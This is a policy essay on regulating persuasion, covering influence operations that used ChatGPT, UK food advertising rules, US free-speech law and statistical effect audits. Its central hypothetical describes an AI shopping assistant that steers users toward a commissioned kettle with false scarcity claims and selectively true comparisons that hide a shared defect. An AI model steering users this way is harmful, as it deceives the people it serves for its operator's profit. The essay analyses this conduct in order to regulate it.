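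Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* makes a similar argument about Germany. Political advertisers spent about €14 million online in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75 percent of political advertising spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent around ten times as much. By the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, official digital advertising had fallen to almost nothing, but the AfD could still rely on influencers and unpaid posts. Who Targets Me, which campaigns for transparent political advertising, thinks this probably helped shape the result. Going by the spending figures, the Greens had much more advertising to lose than the AfD. It is unclear whether losing it changed many votes, and online advertisements may well have little effect on voters.

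### False fronts in Latin America and the Middle East

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* names them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". Both campaigns used AI, but much of the persuasion happened outside it.

The Russian operators ran a Social Research Center that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center's local employees wrote much of its published research and apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official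 denials.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says they mainly used ChatGPT for a more mundane task, writing reports for their superiors. In one report, they described posing as an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. At least one such event took place, and a Polish news story about it drew a response from a member of the European Parliament. But the operators also took credit for events they hadn't caused, so their reports are poor evidence of what they achieved.

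The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles to real publications. They placed nearly 100 articles, including republications, in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Their AI-written social media comments attracted few likes or replies. OpenAI found more generally that false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did. A rule against AI-generated comments would therefore have missed the most successful part of the Iranian campaign.

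Calling this redirection in response to a rule would be a stretch. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, and the operators got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location. But there is no sign that they set up a research centre because another channel had closed. Russian operatives had already posed as an independent news outlet in 2020, and OpenAI says the new campaigns "closely resembled" complex operations from before AI. AI may have changed the cost and quality of the work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian campaign would have struggled much more to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish.

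OpenAI could close the accounts but not withdraw the articles. One outlet, Middle East Monitor, took down the invented journalists' author pages. Posts by another invented journalist were still on the American site Daily Kos, in a section where anyone can publish without staff review.

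## Should rules on AI persuasion target channels, content or effects?

No single kind of rule is enough. A company can get around a channel rule by moving to another channel, and around a content rule by slightly changing how it persuades people. An effect rule is much harder to get around, but someone has to measure the effect and decide whether it is harmful. The most promising approach combines a few specific bans, a broad definition that covers new tactics, and regular experiments to measure how much influence remains.

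### An assistant that earns commission

Suppose people ask an AI shopping assistant which kettle to buy, and the assistant's operator earns commission on one of the kettles. If the operator earned no commission, 9 percent of users would buy that kettle. When the operator promotes it with labelled advertisements in the chat, 14 percent do.

A law then bans labelled advertisements in chat assistants. The operator removes them but has the assistant recommend the sponsored kettle first and falsely claim that only two are left at this price. A second law bans false urgency in every medium. The assistant drops that claim and tells users that the sponsored kettle boils quickly and that some buyers of its main rival complained about the lid. Both statements are true, but the assistant doesn't mention that buyers made the same complaint about the sponsored kettle.

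| Rules in force | What the assistant does | Users who buy the sponsored kettle (percent) | Effect of commission (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shows labelled advertisements | 14 | 5 |
| Ban on labelled advertisements | Ranks the kettle first, with false urgency | 13 | 4 |
| Ban on false urgency as well | Ranks the kettle first, with selective true claims | 12 | 3 |

The two bans reduce the effect from 5 points to 3, even though the operator never stops promoting the kettle. Their drawback is that a ranking doesn't show users that someone has paid, as a labelled advertisement does. That loss may be small, since labels seemed to give people little protection in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

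The three kinds of rule have different strengths:

| | Channel rule | Content rule | Effect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easily can firms get around it? | Easily, if other channels reach the same people | By changing the wording, brand or technique | With difficulty |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Usually | Often, but the meaning may be arguable | Only by measuring |
| What useful persuasion does it block? | Everything it covers in that channel | Little, if the rule is narrow | Little, if regulators judge harm well |
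| How soon does it act? | Immediately | Once someone has defined the technique | After an investigation |

### Channel rules

A channel rule is easy to enforce because breaches are visible. An inspector can see whether a billboard shows a cigarette, and a tester can open a chat assistant and see whether it shows advertisements. Channel rules can also work quickly. In Britain, smokers' awareness of tobacco billboards fell most in the first year of the ban. But someone still has to act on a breach. About a third of smokers in six Chinese cities noticed tobacco advertising on television, where it was already illegal.

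Channel rules are also the easiest to get around. In 1971 American cigarette companies moved about 71 cents of each dollar they cut from broadcasting into other media. The kettle operator doesn't even need to buy space elsewhere, because it already controls the ranking.

These rules seem most useful for protecting children. A law could ban all paid recommendations in companion apps for children without requiring proof that a particular message had harmed a particular child. Children could still see paid recommendations in ordinary assistants, just as they see a brewer's usual branding on alcohol-free beer when they watch rugby. But the ban would keep selling out of the apps where children are most likely to think of the seller as a friend.

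A channel rule can also block useful messages. After the 1971 ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, American smokers became more likely to stay with their usual brand, which Holak and Reddy attribute to people no longer hearing about new brands. A ban on labelled advertisements could stop shoppers from hearing about a better kettle from a new company. Banning all persuasion in chat assistants would be far worse, because an assistant couldn't talk someone out of buying an unsafe kettle.

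### Content rules

Under a content rule, companies know in advance what they mustn't do, and the rule applies wherever they do it. France's rule on what alcohol marketing may show covered Carlsberg's packaging as well as its advertisements. Similarly, a rule against false urgency would still apply if the kettle operator moved from text chat to a voice assistant or email.

A narrow content rule also still allows most useful persuasion. French alcohol advertisements can describe a drink's strength and origin, and the shopping assistant can explain why one kettle is better than another.

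Companies can often get around content rules by using different content to similar effect. Carlsberg replaced its name with "Probably" at Euro 2016, and people still argue about whether that was an alcohol advertisement. An inspector can check an assistant's claim that there are "only two left" against the stock records, but selective true claims are much harder to police because the inspector has to know what the assistant left out and whether it would have mattered to the shopper. A law could require balanced comparisons, but it would still have to allow some omissions because every recommendation leaves something out.

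Content rules can apply from the first day, if the government brings them into force. Ireland's limit on what alcohol advertisements can say was still not in force more than seven years after Parliament passed it.

### A gap in Britain's food advertising rules

The UK's new food advertising rules show that a ban's reach can depend heavily on how it defines the advertising it covers. Since 5 January 2026, the rules have barred large companies from advertising "less healthy" food and drink on television between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., and from paying to advertise it online at any time. But they exempt brand advertising, so a company can still promote its name or a range of products if the advertisement doesn't depict a specific less healthy product.

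The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates British advertising, applied this exemption to an Instagram advertisement with two cartoon M&M's, one round and green and the other oval and yellow. The ASA decided that the green character represented a range, because several varieties of M&M's are round. Only Peanut M&M's are oval, so the yellow character depicted a specific product and the advertisement broke the rules. Mars, which makes M&M's, could apparently run the same advertisement with only the green character, even though every variety of M&M's counts as less healthy.

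The UK government left this gap deliberately. Its *Response to brand advertising exemption from advertising restrictions for less healthy food* (2025) explains that regulators must judge an advertisement by its content and not by what people associate with the brand. The government didn't want to "pigeon-hole" brands as less healthy, and hoped to encourage companies to improve their recipes and promote healthier options. That aim is reasonable for a company with healthier products, but it doesn't justify exempting a range that has none.

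A narrower exemption could keep the incentive. *Mind the gaps*, a report by Bone, Beloe and colleagues for the British research foundation Nesta, suggests allowing brand advertising only when it features a healthier product, and compares this to Abu Dhabi's approach. Norway has gone further for alcohol by banning advertising for other products that share an alcoholic drink's brand.

The definition of a less healthy product leaves further gaps. It covers only 13 categories of food and drink, which omit chocolate spread and toffee-coated nuts. It also relies on a nutritional scoring system from 2004–05. The Obesity Health Alliance's *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026) looked at seven products that passed the old system and appeared in advertisements during a family television final. It estimated that six would fail the updated version. This is a small sample from a campaign group, but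 it shows how a definition can become outdated even if companies do nothing to avoid it.

Bone and colleagues estimate that the restrictions cover 8 percent of food and drink advertising spending but will remove only about 1 percent. They assume that companies will switch half of the £190 million spent on restricted advertisements to brand advertising. They then use a government estimate that companies will move 79 percent of the rest to other media, such as billboards. That leaves a cut of about £20 million.

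This is a projection, and Bone and colleagues call the first assumption tentative. But even if companies switched nothing to brand advertising, the second assumption would leave only £40 million, or under 2 percent of total spending. The calculation also measures spending rather than persuasion. A billboard showing a logo may sell fewer biscuits than a film of someone eating them, and there is little reliable evidence on how brand-only advertising affects what people eat.

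Food companies may have started moving their advertising outdoors before the ban took effect. Food Foundation's *Regulation failing as report shows food industry finds new ways to advertise* reports that they increased their outdoor advertising spending by 28 percent between 2021 and 2024, and concludes that they "simply shifted" in response to the coming ban. But outdoor advertising had been growing and television advertising shrinking since long before the government announced its plans. Reaching each television viewer had also become much more expensive, which gave companies a reason to move regardless of the ban.

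There is better evidence that companies changed what their advertisements show. Business Quarter's *Advertising restrictions reshape British Christmas campaigns* (2026) describes an analysis of 210 Christmas advertisements. The share showing an identifiable less healthy food fell from 23 percent in 2024 to 2 percent in 2026 (one of that year's 54 advertisements), while the share featuring celebrities rose from 30 to 56 percent. Some food companies may have replaced less healthy food with celebrities, but the sample also included retailers such as JD Sports, which had no such food to remove. The analysis didn't measure spending or sales.

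Companies could easily use a similar exemption in a chat assistant. If a law banned paid recommendations of specific products but allowed brand promotion, the assistant could praise the kettle's manufacturer and wait for the user to ask what the company sells. The British rules also exempt a company's own website and app, so a supermarket could presumably have its own assistant recommend biscuits.

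### Effect rules and effect audits

A rule that targets effects applies to the operator earning commission on kettles whether it uses advertisements, rankings or selective claims, because in each case the commission changes what people buy. But such a rule can take years to work if officials are slow to apply it. Thailand's health ministry didn't apply the country's broad 1992 definition of advertising to cigarette displays until 2005.

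A chat operator can measure its influence with a randomised experiment, which tobacco researchers couldn't do for television commercials. In an effect audit, the assistant would serve a random half of users without taking account of which kettle earned a commission, and the operator would compare what the two groups bought.

Suppose each group has 10,000 users, and 12 percent buy the sponsored kettle with commission on and 9 percent with it off. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of

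√(0.12 × 0.88 / 10,000 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0043, or 0.43 points.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 3.8 points, which is 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If each group had only 200 users, the interval would run from about −3 to 9 points, and the auditor couldn't tell the effect from zero. An audit needs roughly 1,600 users per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point effect.

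Finding out whether a particular ban worked takes more users. In the example, the ban on false urgency reduced the effect from 4 points to 3. The results of two audits with 10,000 users in each group would be compatible with anything from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 0.2. A large operator could easily include 100,000 users per group, but a small one couldn't.

Averages can also hide harm to a few people. If 2 percent of users are especially easy to pressure, each group of 10,000 contains only about 200 of them. The audit would detect a very large effect on these users but not a 3-point one.

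The audit could also underestimate the influence of commission if the operator trained the assistant on sales made while commission was on, because the assistant might keep favouring the sponsored kettle after the operator switches commission off. Auditors would therefore need access to the training methods as well as the sales figures.

### Is a 3-point effect harmful?

The audit shows that commission led three more people in every 100 to buy the sponsored kettle, but not that it harmed them. A regulator can treat almost any extra cigarette sale as harmful, but it needs a benchmark to judge whether an extra kettle sale harms the buyer.

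One benchmark is the cost to users. If the sponsored kettle costs £40 and is no better than a £30 rival, 300 of the 10,000 users with commission switched on lose £10 each. That averages 30p per user, or £1.5 million in total across an operator's 5 million users. But if the £40 kettle lasts twice as long as its rival, those 300 people are probably better off.

Another benchmark is what people would choose if they were well informed. Suppose the regulator gives a random sample of shoppers an independent comparison and plenty of time, and 11 percent of them choose the sponsored kettle. The assistant's figure is 1 point above this benchmark with commission on and 2 points below it with commission off. Commission has brought the overall figure closer to informed choice, although the wrong people may be buying the kettle.

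A regulator could also look at returns, complaints and whether buyers would choose the same kettle again. These are better measures of people's welfare, but they take longer to collect, and many people won't bother to return a cheap product they regret buying.

Operators and campaigners will each prefer the benchmark that supports their case, so the regulator should choose one before seeing the results. For ordinary shopping, a sensible test might be whether commission makes people pay more for products that are no better. The regulator would also have to set a threshold for harm. Under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, a loss of £10 on a kettle is very unlikely to count as significant harm, even if many thousands of people lose that much.

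### Clear rules or broad standards?

A legislator can write a clear rule, such as "no commission above 5 percent", or a broad standard, such as "no unfair steering". Companies can follow a clear rule without asking a lawyer about every message, but they can also see exactly what it doesn't cover. American tobacco companies, for example, got around a size limit on shop signs by grouping small signs together.

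A broad standard covers tactics that nobody has thought of yet, but it can also make companies cautious about harmless ones. WHO, for example, reads the tobacco treaty's definition broadly enough to count vending machines as advertising. The public loses little when cigarette companies are cautious, but an AI assistant would be less useful if it avoided recommending any kettle in case this steered people unfairly.

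Firms that want certainty may also press governments to narrow a broad standard. In early 2025 the ASA's draft guidance on the food rules suggested that some brand-only advertisements might be restricted if people strongly associated the brand with a less healthy product. After food companies objected, the government narrowed the restriction by writing the brand exemption into law. Only 24 of the 65 respondents to its consultation agreed that the draft law made the treatment of brand advertising clear.

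Rulings on individual cases can gradually make a standard more precise, as the M&M's decision did, but they often come too late to stop a campaign. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) describes rulings from 15 April, more than three months after the rules began. The M&M's advertisement ran on 9 January, but the ASA didn't announce its decision on a campaign group's challenge until 8 July, according to Just Food. *Mars rebuked again by UK watchdog over HFSS ad rules* (Bhowmik, 2026) reports that Mars broke the rules again later in the year.

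Rulings can also be hard to generalise from. Gordons LLP's *ASA ruling on collaborative promotional advert for ‘less healthy’ foods* (2026) describes an Instagram advertisement for a competition to win Cadbury Easter treats. The ASA found that the advertisement was for identifiable less healthy products but didn't uphold the complaint, presumably because of the brand exemption. It upheld a complaint about the linked webpage, which showed specific products.

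### What American law allows

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits all three kinds of rule. Courts usually judge limits on commercial speech with the four-part test from Central Hudson, a 1980 case. They consider whether the speech is lawful and not misleading, whether the government has a substantial interest, whether the rule directly advances that interest, and whether it restricts more speech than necessary.

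In *44 Liquormart, Inc. v. Rhode Island* (1996), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected a state ban on advertising alcohol prices except inside shops. The case began with a newspaper advertisement that gave no alcohol prices, but listed low prices for peanuts and crisps and had the word "WOW" next to pictures of rum and vodka. State officials decided that this implied low alcohol prices and fined the shop $400.

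Rhode Island argued that the ban reduced drinking by keeping prices high, but the trial judge found no significant effect on consumption. The justices noted that the state could raise taxes or set minimum prices without restricting speech. Three justices also said in the lead opinion that rules against misleading or aggressive sales practices deserve less strict review than bans on truthful information, but no other justice joined that part.

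In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed Massachusetts rules on tobacco advertising and sales. Federal law already prevented the state from regulating cigarette advertising in this way, so the free-speech ruling on advertising covered only cigars and smokeless tobacco. The state had banned outdoor advertisements for these products within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. The Court accepted that the ban could reduce underage use, but rejected it because it came close to a complete ban in some areas. It also rejected a rule that kept indoor advertisements at least five feet above the floor, partly because children could look up and see them. But it upheld rules that made shops keep cigarettes, cigars and smokeless tobacco behind the counter.

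These decisions make it hard for American legislators to decide how broad a ban should be. If a ban leaves companies many other channels, they may move their advertising there, and the state may struggle to show that the ban works. But a court may find that a ban leaving almost no other channels restricts too much speech. The lead opinion in 44 Liquormart treated the loss of "alternative channels of communication" as a special danger of complete bans, whereas public health campaigners see closing those channels as the main advantage of such bans.

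In the kettle example, the ban on false urgency would be the easiest to defend, because false claims mislead people. A ban on all labelled advertisements would be much harder to defend, since many are truthful. A ban on selective true claims would fall somewhere between, depending on whether a court thinks the omission misleads shoppers. Effect audits could help a state defend a ban by supplying the kind of evidence Rhode Island lacked.

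A broad rule against harmful effects could still fail in court. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against social media features that companies know can have harmful effects, because it probably prohibited too much protected speech. By contrast, another judge refused in August 2026 to block California's limits on personalised feeds for children. According to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026), the judge saw these feeds as predictions of what users would watch, not as messages from the company.

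The California ruling suggests that states may have more freedom to regulate how an assistant ranks products than what it says about them. But it is a preliminary decision by one judge. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises it for protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. A chatbot that explains its recommendation in sentences also looks more like a speaker than a video feed does.

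It is still unclear whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) notes that the first court to face the issue was "not prepared" to call it speech at that stage, and that the case then settled. Lyons thinks many outputs are protected. *AI + 1A* (Bartholdi, 2026) also argues for protection, because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and AI companies make expressive choices when they train their models. Even if both are right, a paid kettle recommendation would probably count as commercial speech, which has less protection than political speech.

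Monitoring may face legal challenges too. Lawfare describes a lawsuit by xAI against a California law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law, but xAI appealed. The outcome could affect whether states can make operators publish audit results.

### Combining the rules

A government could start by banning specific practices that are easy to identify and have little value, such as false urgency, hidden commissions and paid recommendations in children's companion apps. Operators would know exactly what was prohibited, and the bans would take effect immediately. But if these were the only rules, operators would also know which practices were still allowed.

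A broad definition would cover more of the practices firms adopt after a ban. Like the tobacco treaty, it could include any commercial practice whose aim or likely effect is to promote a product. But the rules shouldn't ban everything the definition covers, because most recommendations are useful. They could let the regulator supervise all paid influence and restrict a practice after finding that it harmed shoppers. Operators who weren't sure whether a practice was allowed could ask for approval in advance.

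Britain's tobacco law showed that a broad definition doesn't help much if officials are slow to apply it. A law on AI persuasion could require the regulator to respond to new evidence within a fixed period, such as six months.

To gather that evidence, the regulator should start tracking the likely substitutes before a ban on labelled advertisements begins. These include rankings, follow-up messages, discounts and the claims assistants make about rival products. Spending records would be a poor guide because changing a ranking costs almost nothing. They can also mislead when the categories change, as the American cigarette figures did. Audits of effects before and after the ban would be more useful because they would measure the remaining influence even if nobody had identified the new tactic.

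Regular audits would be too expensive for small operators and too imprecise for those with few users. The regulator could audit only large companies, much as the British food rules exempt businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Small companies would still have to follow the specific bans. A large company might avoid audits by selling through many small ones, so the regulator should count an assistant's users across all the businesses that share it.

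Governments could also regulate how operators are paid. If the law required the same commission on every kettle, the operator would have much less reason to favour one. In the United States, such a rule might be easier to defend than a limit on what the assistant says, because it concerns a business arrangement. But manufacturers could reward operators in other ways, just as tobacco companies gave Australian shopkeepers holidays and tickets to sporting events. An operator could also sell its own kettle and keep the whole profit. An audit could still test for favouritism by comparing the normal assistant with a version that ignored how much the operator earned from each sale.
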